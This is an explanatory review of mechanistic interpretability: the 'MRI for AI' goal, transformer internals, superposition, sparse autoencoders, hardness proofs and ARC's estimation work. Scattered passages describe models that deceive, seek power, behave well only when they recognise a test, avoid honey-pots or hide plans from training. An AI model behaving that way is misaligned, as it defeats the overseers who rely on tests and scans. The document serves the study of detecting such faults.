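# Mechanistic interpretability as an "MRI for AI": what it can deliver and what regulators can require

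## What "an MRI for AI" means and what there is to scan

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set the field the goal of building the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scanner for AI models. He wants developers to be able to give a state-of-the-art model a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and weaknesses to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The scan would also show the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would then treat the problems and scan the model again to see whether the treatment worked, much as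 a doctor does with a patient.

The case for a scan is that developers choose a model's architecture, data and training procedure, but nobody designs the mechanisms that result. Asking the model about itself is of limited use because deception is one of the faults in question. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but no one should rely on it. He therefore wants the scan to be a check that the training process has had no chance to influence. This means developers should not train a model to produce good scans, and they should not consult the scan too often while adjusting the training, since each look lets a little information from the scan into the training process.

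Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this standard within 5 to 10 years, and he set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared this might be too late, because he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought it did not yet make sense to require companies to run such scans, and preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

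Amodei made an earlier, more modest version of the essay's comparison in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he described interpretability as an X-ray of the model, closer to an assessment than to an intervention. He said an MRI can predict "above random chance" whether someone is a psychopath, and he hoped that looking at a model's broad features could similarly show whether its internal plans differ from how it appears on the outside. He added that "we're never going to have a guarantee". The phrase "MRI for AI" therefore covers both predicting better than chance and finding most problems, which is a much higher standard.

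### Inside a language model

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Dursley" becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A good model assigns most of the probability to "urs".

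To get there, the model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds its result to the list:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information from one token's position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes how much every earlier token should count for the current one, then copies information in those proportions. The feed-forward part consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

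An examiner can study a network's weights or its activations. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given piece of text, so they change with the prompt.

For the Dursley prompt, researchers know a mechanism that predicts "urs" after the final "D". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found it in very small models that had attention but no feed-forward neurons, and described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head in one layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's list, so the list for "urs" shows that "D" came before it. In a later layer, another head, which they named an induction head, starts from the final "D", gives most weight to the token whose record matches, and raises the probability of that token, "urs". The induction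 head depends on the record added by the earlier head, and they found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

Real models are much bigger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In large models the running list can have tens of thousands of entries, and each feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the list has entries. A fifty-layer model therefore has about two hundred neurons for each entry in the list that carries information between them.

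The first problem with the MRI comparison is that it understates how much access researchers have to a model. A hospital scanner gives an indirect, blurred picture of living tissue, whereas a developer can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and run the same prompt again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that biology allows no such access. Nearly all the difficulty lies in working out what the weights and activations mean.

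### Features, circuits and the two kinds of method

The basic unit researchers look for is the feature, a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that stands for one concept. The term "direction" comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), where it means a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's weight for that neuron and adds up the results. For the token "dog", a model might have features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai and colleagues). In the simplest case one neuron carries one feature, but often a neuron carries several. *Zoom In* reports a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This is a sign of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

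A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one step of a computation. In the same image classifier, a car detector used features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. Later researchers extended the term to attention heads, so the pair of heads that completes "Dursley" is also a circuit. Circuits are scientifically attractive because a proposed one can be wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

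Between about 2014 and 2020, researchers studied vision models and found neurons for curves, wheels, dog heads and other features. *Zoom In* drew on this work to argue that researchers should study features and circuits, but conceded that the field had no shared way to evaluate its results. In 2021 Amodei, Chris Olah and others, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. They made sense of attention heads sooner than neurons, most of which responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. To get around this, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Anthropic then moved on to circuits, and those results, together with an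 exercise in which teams searched a model for a fault that colleagues had planted, made him optimistic in 2025.

All of this work is white-box, meaning that it reads a model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. They include interviewing a model and older techniques that explain a decision by altering the input and watching how the output changes. The logit lens, a simple white-box tool, converts the running list after a middle layer into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. Applied to the Dursley prompt, it would show at what depth "urs" first gets the highest score. Researchers can also use white-box methods to change a model's internals. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

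### What makes a medical scan useful

Doctors can act on a scan because researchers have measured how often it is wrong. MRI of the prostate is a well-studied example. Bao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance benchmarks of MRI for prostate cancer*, compared the radiology reports of 20,429 men at nine Chinese institutions with tissue samples or, for some men, years of follow-up. Radiologists score these scans from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer. When a score of 3 or more counts as positive, the scan catches 92.6% of significant cancers and correctly clears 51.5% of the men without one. With a cut-off of 4, it catches 81.5% of significant cancers and clears 78.1% of the men without one.

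Close to 47% of the men in the study had significant cancer. Among 1,000 such men, the looser cut-off would clear about 310, but about 34 of those, or one in nine, would have significant cancer. A doctor who knows this can decide whether to order a biopsy anyway. Nobody can yet make this calculation for a scan of an AI model in general use.

It also matters that radiologists agree on how to read a scan. In *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026) describe technical standards that specify even the thickness of the image slices, and a quality score whose lowest grade means the radiologist should not rate the scan for cancer. They also call for structured training of readers and complain that practice still varies widely. At most of the hospitals that Bao and colleagues studied, junior radiologists read each scan first, and seniors with more than ten years' experience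 then reviewed it. Even trained readers differ, though. In *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* (2026), three radiologists scored the same scans with an agreement of 0.75, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, yet the share of men without significant cancer whom they correctly cleared ranged from 20% to 46%. The medical standard is therefore lower than the metaphor suggests, but its errors are documented.

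Agreed readings are a particular problem for interpretability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) kept the model and the task the same and varied the analysis among defensible choices. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, while the second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. This is a more basic disagreement than radiologists have when they score the same lump 3 or 4. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time, far above the 20% that the study had set in advance as the threshold for a serious problem.

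In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, a common one at the time, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, because several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, give plausible explanations even of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. For example, a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success by reading such a network's activations. The paper recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the network, and counting only what the trained network shows beyond that.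 The salmon study and, more or less, Amodei's example of the psychopath belong to research on brain activity, whereas clinical scans for cancer can be checked against a tissue sample.

The checkup Amodei describes also resembles one of the more doubtful uses of clinical MRI, whole-body screening of healthy people. According to *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (2026), such scans find cancer in 1% to 2% of people without symptoms and incidental findings in as many as 97%, and there are no data on whether they improve survival.

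### Four claims an examination might support

People who speak of scanning a model may have quite different results in mind. It helps to separate four claims, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Presence: a property the examiner already had in mind is there.
2. Discovery: the examination has turned up a property that nobody had specified.
3. Explanation: this particular output came about in this way.
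4. Absence: the model does not have the property.

Like a prostate scan, a probe checks whether one particular thing is present. It is a simple classifier that detects a chosen property from a model's activations. To train one, the examiner picks a concept, such as deception, and collects examples with and without it. Because the examples carry known answers, the examiner can count the probe's errors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a probe can accurately predict from one layer that a model will refuse a harmful request, without showing that this layer produces the refusal. Something earlier may cause both the 
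refusal and the pattern the probe detects. Correlation may be good enough for an alarm, but it is not enough for repairing the model.

Discovery starts without a concept to look for. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering and divide it into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Testing is the hard step, because there is no known answer to check against when a fault is unexpected. With millions of candidate features, some will look meaningful by chance, just as an fMRI scan of a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity. Joshi and colleagues also note that a description may predict when a feature is active without explaining how it affects the output.

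An explanation concerns a single event, such as the moment a model gave a user dangerous instructions. Experiments that switch a component off usually measure an average effect over many prompts, which does not establish what happened in this case. Unlike accident investigators, researchers can replay the event with one activation changed. But large networks contain redundant pathways. If either of two pathways would have produced the answer alone, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it played no part.

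The claim that a model has no fault is the hardest to support, because a single overlooked mechanism, or one untried input that triggers it, makes the claim false. If Anthropic's 30 million features were drawn from a billion, the dictionary covered about 3% of them, and searching it could not have ruled out much. Yet a worried public would take a clean scan to mean that the model has no faults. Doctors can't guarantee absence either; a clear prostate scan gives only the odds that a patient has cancer, based on thousands of tissue samples. An examiner of AI models could also give odds, but only after measuring how often the method misses known faults.

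## Mathematical results on whether a network can be fully explained

A complete explanation of a network would let an examiner work out what it would do with every possible input, and so support any claim about it, including that a fault is absent. Nobody has such an explanation for a language model, and several mathematical results suggest that one may be unattainable. These results rest on assumptions that real models may not meet, so the assumptions need as much attention as the conclusions.

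### Storing more features than neurons

Superposition is easiest to see in a layer with two neurons and three features, A, B and C. Each feature is a direction in the plane, and the three point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

An examiner reads off a feature by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, which is the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. Networks commonly set negative results to zero, as in the last column.

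| Active features | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read perfectly. When A and B are both at full strength, the readings pick out the right features but at half their true strength. A strong feature can hide a weak one, as happens to B in the third row, and three equally strong features cancel out, giving the same readings as if none were active. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are seldom active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks and found that the networks packed features this way when each feature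 was rare enough.

A wide layer has room for far more directions. A layer of 4,096 neurons has at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more if the network can tolerate dot products of up to 0.1, or angles within 6 degrees of perpendicular. Two random directions in such a layer have a dot product that averages 0 and typically differs from it by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The chance of exceeding 0.1 is roughly one in seven billion. Ten million random directions form about 50 trillion pairs, of which roughly 7,000 would exceed the limit. Discarding one direction from each of those pairs leaves nearly ten million, or more than 2,400 for every neuron.

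The layer can't use all these features at once. Small overlaps with random signs add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so 100 other features at full strength would typically disturb a reading by about 0.16, and 1,000 by about 0.5, as much as in the triangle. Counting neurons therefore gives an examiner little idea of how many features there are. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features, though researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how far real models mix unrelated concepts within a neuron.

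### When several explanations fit

Even a simple behaviour can have more than one explanation. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might compute "at least one, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both are correct for all four possible inputs, and a network with extra neurons could contain both. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied logical functions like this one in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite this work as showing that many algorithms can fit the same network.

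The networks were tiny, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, where the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they do the analysis. Circuits are also only one form of explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that step through a finite set of states.

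Uniqueness seems not to matter for many repairs. If two explanations both predict what happens when an engineer changes the network, the engineer can use either. Uniqueness matters more for safety. Suppose a model refused to help with fraud in every test. "It refuses to help with fraud" and "it refuses when it recognises a test" fit the results equally well but make opposite predictions about what it will do for a real fraudster.

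Sutter and colleagues then proved a stronger result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the framework for avoiding "just-so" stories about a model's internals. In one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver is the second person introduced. If so, it answers with the first name, and otherwise with the second. To test this, a researcher runs the model on two such sentences and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds this record from one run into the other. The model's answer should then change exactly when the algorithm's answer would.

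To find that part, the researcher trains a map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that the record has a place of its own. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that models encode concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task passes this test on any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

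- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If an activation still identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer and return an activation that produces that answer.

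Their experiments dropped the last assumption and still got near-perfect scores. They tested models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, and only the two larger ones had learned the task. A flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly even to models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly on it at every step, including before training began.

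Sutter and colleagues discuss two good replies. The first is that linear maps have this problem to a lesser degree. They came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. However, nobody has shown that models encode every concept linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some in other ways. The second reply is that a perfect match on familiar examples may be memorisation. The map's score fell sharply when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. A researcher can therefore catch many false explanations by testing on new names, and by running the method on a randomised copy of the network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. I see this theorem as a reason for strict controls rather than a refutation of causal methods.

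### The cost of finding a circuit

An examiner who knows exactly what kind of circuit to look for cannot feasibly find it by checking every subset of neurons, because a network of just 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer search could avoid checking them all. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of feed-forward layers and are a component of language models.

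One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that, on its own, produces the same output as the whole network for one known input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable. If the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder.

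Some more modest questions are easy. Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a circuit that reproduces the output, together with one neuron whose removal from the circuit changes that output. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons from the whole network one at a time. If the empty network gives a different output, the output must change at some step, and the neurons present just before that step form the circuit. The circuit may still include many neurons that do nothing. It is also easy to find neurons that respond to every example on one list and to none on another, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect a concept chosen in advance.

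Critics usually object that hardness results concern the worst case. Software solves many large NP-complete problems in practice because real instances have structure that the worst ones lack, and trained networks might have such structure too. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it, since existing search methods often return circuits that are inconsistent with one another or fail on new inputs. They suggest that popular methods, which remove one component at a time, in effect solve the easier problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Such partial guarantees look like a more realistic aim than finding the smallest circuit for every input.

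### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A single dangerous output proves that a network can produce one, but a proof that it never will has to cover every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different prompts of just 20 tokens.

Adolfi and colleagues give an exact version of this asymmetry. They ask whether a model's output on a given input would stay the same if any few neurons in a chosen set were removed. A single counterexample proves that it would not, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once. Proving that the output would stay the same requires covering every possible combination, and in general nobody knows a short proof that others could check quickly. Checking every combination is feasible when the set is small, so an examiner may be able to prove a narrow claim of robustness even if they can't prove a general one.

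Random testing can show that failures are probably rare, but it can't prove that they never happen. If a developer draws a million prompts at random from real use and sees no failure, the failure rate is probably below about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold for capable systems. AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, points out in the rules of one contest that such a system is unlikely to fall for a "honey-pot", a situation set up to tempt it into misbehaving.

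Reading the weights may not get around this, because an adversary could make them unreadable. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled in a similar way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this, but the possibility of such scrambling rules out a general method that works on every network, and is why the centre's researchers want to watch the network while it trains.

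### The Alignment Research Center's programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants explanations that a computer can use to calculate how often a model will misbehave, even if people can't read them. According to a summary of ARC's *Competing with sampling*, such an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the model itself. ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to the network, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Amodei wants developers to keep their scans out of training. ARC's plan is more demanding because its estimate would have to stay accurate while the model was being trained to lower it.

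ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is a method of working from the weights that estimates average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the simple case of multilayer perceptrons with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. The method starts with the known statistics of the inputs: the average of each number, how pairs of numbers vary together, and measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics until it reaches the output, without running any inputs through the network.

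For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method's computing time grows in proportion to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer and ε is the error. Sampling takes time in proportion to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with the network's width. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions began to do worse than sampling.

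The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. Sampling doesn't help when an event is so rare that it probably won't appear in the sample. The new method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples require. An examiner would want such estimates for failures that nobody has seen, but so far the method works only for untrained networks.

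In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods. They limited the contest to random networks, and AIcrowd calls trained ones "remarkably hard" on its contest page. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and had a deadline of 17 October.

The *Mike's-Eye View* post, which gives one researcher's opinion, says that ARC's researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and feed it into an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation, describes two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network was. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of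 achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance they will know within 6 to 12 months.

A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that, even if both bets succeeded, an explanation of why a model performs well in training might leave out a hidden plan that doesn't affect its performance there. Someone at ARC later claimed that the answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but did not promise that they would reassure critics.

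### What remains to be measured

An examiner can't use any of these results to determine how many features a particular model has, how much they overlap, or whether its dangerous concepts lie along directions that a linear method can find. A proof that some networks are impossible to search doesn't identify which ones, and a method that works on random weights may fail on trained ones. Even a perfect account of a model's internals wouldn't reveal its failure rate in use, because that also depends on what people ask it. Someone has to count those requests, because, as the *Mike's-Eye View* post concedes, nobody can deduce how often users want homework help and how often they want relationship advice.

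## Measurements of how much of a network its features and neurons explain

Researchers have to measure how much of a particular language model they can explain, because no theorem settles it. From 2023 they mostly used sparse autoencoders, and in 2026 several groups went back to the model's own neurons. A full list of neurons covers everything the feed-forward layers do, while an autoencoder always leaves out part of the activation. For years, though, hardly anyone could say what most neurons were for.

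### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher first runs the model on a great deal of text and records its activations at one layer. The autoencoder then handles each activation x in two steps. Its encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a strength a, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant and setting any negative result to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction v by that strength and adds up the results. *From What to How* (2025), which applies the method to a model that processes images, writes the outcome as a sum:

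x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here b is a constant vector and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. In the standard version, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = |ε|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of features, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Without the second penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce x with thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the neurons. But this penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If an activation consists of a single feature at strength 1, and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns the feature a strength of 0.9. Some autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

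Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on the website of the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, explains that the method assumes networks store at least some of their features as directions that may overlap. The autoencoder will still produce a dictionary if a network stores something in another way.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows what can go wrong. Suppose training has found the right directions, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder uses the same directions and adds no constants.

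| Features really present | Activation | Features reported | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | A at 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| A and B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | A and B at 0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | A at 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.12 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the last row, the reconstruction is perfect even though the autoencoder has missed all three features. Better training can't fully fix this. The encoder can read A correctly whether it occurs alone, with B or with C only if its sum for A stays the same when B or C is added. In two dimensions, that is possible only if the encoder gives the same sum for every input.

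A different problem with a bigger dictionary is that it can list a combination of concepts as if it were a single concept. A and B together produce the activation (0.5, 0.87). A fourth entry pointing in exactly that direction could reproduce it using one feature at strength 1 instead of two features, which halves the penalty. If A and B often occur together, training will favour the fourth entry.

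No one can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. One model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description. Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and the score measures how often it is right. A high score means that the description picks out the right passages, but the network may not use the feature. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, which researchers couldn't learn from the label alone.

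### The dictionaries of 2024 and what they left out

Dictionaries appealed to researchers because individual neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated neurons and dictionary features from a tiny one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

A year later they studied a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest of their three dictionaries had 34 million entries and covered one layer in the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, about 65% of the entries never became active in a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million working features. If the model has a billion features, as Amodei thought even a small one might,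 the dictionary covered closer to 1% of them than 3%. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), listed missing features as one of the five hurdles the field faced next.

In the same year, OpenAI used an autoencoder to build a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. To measure what the dictionary missed, the researchers replaced the model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and ran the remaining layers on them. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

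Most papers at the time reported the damage in a way that made it look smaller. They usually measured a language model's predictions by its prediction loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder in place, and rises to 12 if researchers replace the layer's activations with zeros. A paper could report that the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss. But on the Chinchilla curve, a 2022 formula that relates loss to training compute, going from 2.0 to 2.2 is like training with about 1/25 of the compute.

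The researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which may reduce performance further. He also warned that a dictionary might capture only 10% of a model's features and still raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit.

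Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, basically agreed, replying to Bushnaq that comparisons with zeroed activations give "misleadingly big numbers". He added that reconstruction is only one measure of quality, and that another is whether researchers can say exactly when each feature will be active. The criticism also seemed true to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, though he finds it hard to choose the right curve for converting loss into compute. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. That is a reasonable defence for someone who needs only one good feature, for example to detect fraud. It doesn't help an examiner who wants to show that a fault is absent, since the fault may be in the part the dictionary leaves out.

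### Repeat runs and random controls

If a dictionary listed the features that a model really uses, a second dictionary trained on the same data should list much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random numbers from which training starts. With dictionaries of 131,000 entries for one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, different runs shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same problem in three models. Autoencoders trained with a penalty for using features were more stable than the newer kind that keeps a fixed number of features active.

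"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" describes a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not as a complete list of the features the model uses. An examiner who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary can't conclude much, because another training run might produce one.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the randomised-network control to Pythia models of a wide range of sizes. The researchers trained autoencoders on the real models and on copies with random weights, then automatically labelled and scored the features from both. In many settings, the random copies got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of the real models.

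A network with random weights still passes its input along, so the token "dog" produces a characteristic activation that an autoencoder can pick out. The resulting feature does track dogs, but it reflects the input text and nothing the network has learned. The trained models tended to have more abstract features, active across many different words, so a measure of abstractness can distinguish trained networks from random ones where the usual scores can't.

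*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. In some versions, the researchers fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. As in the last row of the table, but on a larger scale, good reconstruction was little evidence that the features were right.

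Defenders of sparse autoencoders have answered some of the doubts about them. Many dictionaries contain features that are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of all tokens, and these probably come from the model rather than from an accident of the autoencoder's training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, and hardly any new features of this kind appeared. Some of them track a token's position in the text, and others relate to how uncertain the model is about the next token. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how differently autoencoder features and a model's own units respond to different concepts, and found larger differences for the features.

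Both replies support the view that autoencoders find real structure in activations, but neither shows that the network computes with the units they find. That doubt is a large part of why researchers re-examined neurons.

### The return to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. One was an image classifier's neuron for cats and cars, which had helped persuade researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's article on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

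He also retrained the classifier with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for broad concepts, such as cars in general, which divided into many specific kinds of car in bigger versions. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated features whenever they run short of neurons, because the smallest versions would then have mixed them the most.

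Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, which push the running list of numbers in opposite directions, so he counts it as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

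Some of that rise comes from better tools and newer models, and some from a different idea of what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who looked only at the finished neuron might list two unrelated jobs, but Cammarata sees one job with an offshoot. The count also depends on how strong a response must be to count as a job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the exact percentage depends on such thresholds.

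Even if the figures are right, they leave many poles unexplained. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2% to 4% amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000. A developer looking for a rare hidden behaviour would want to know what these poles do.

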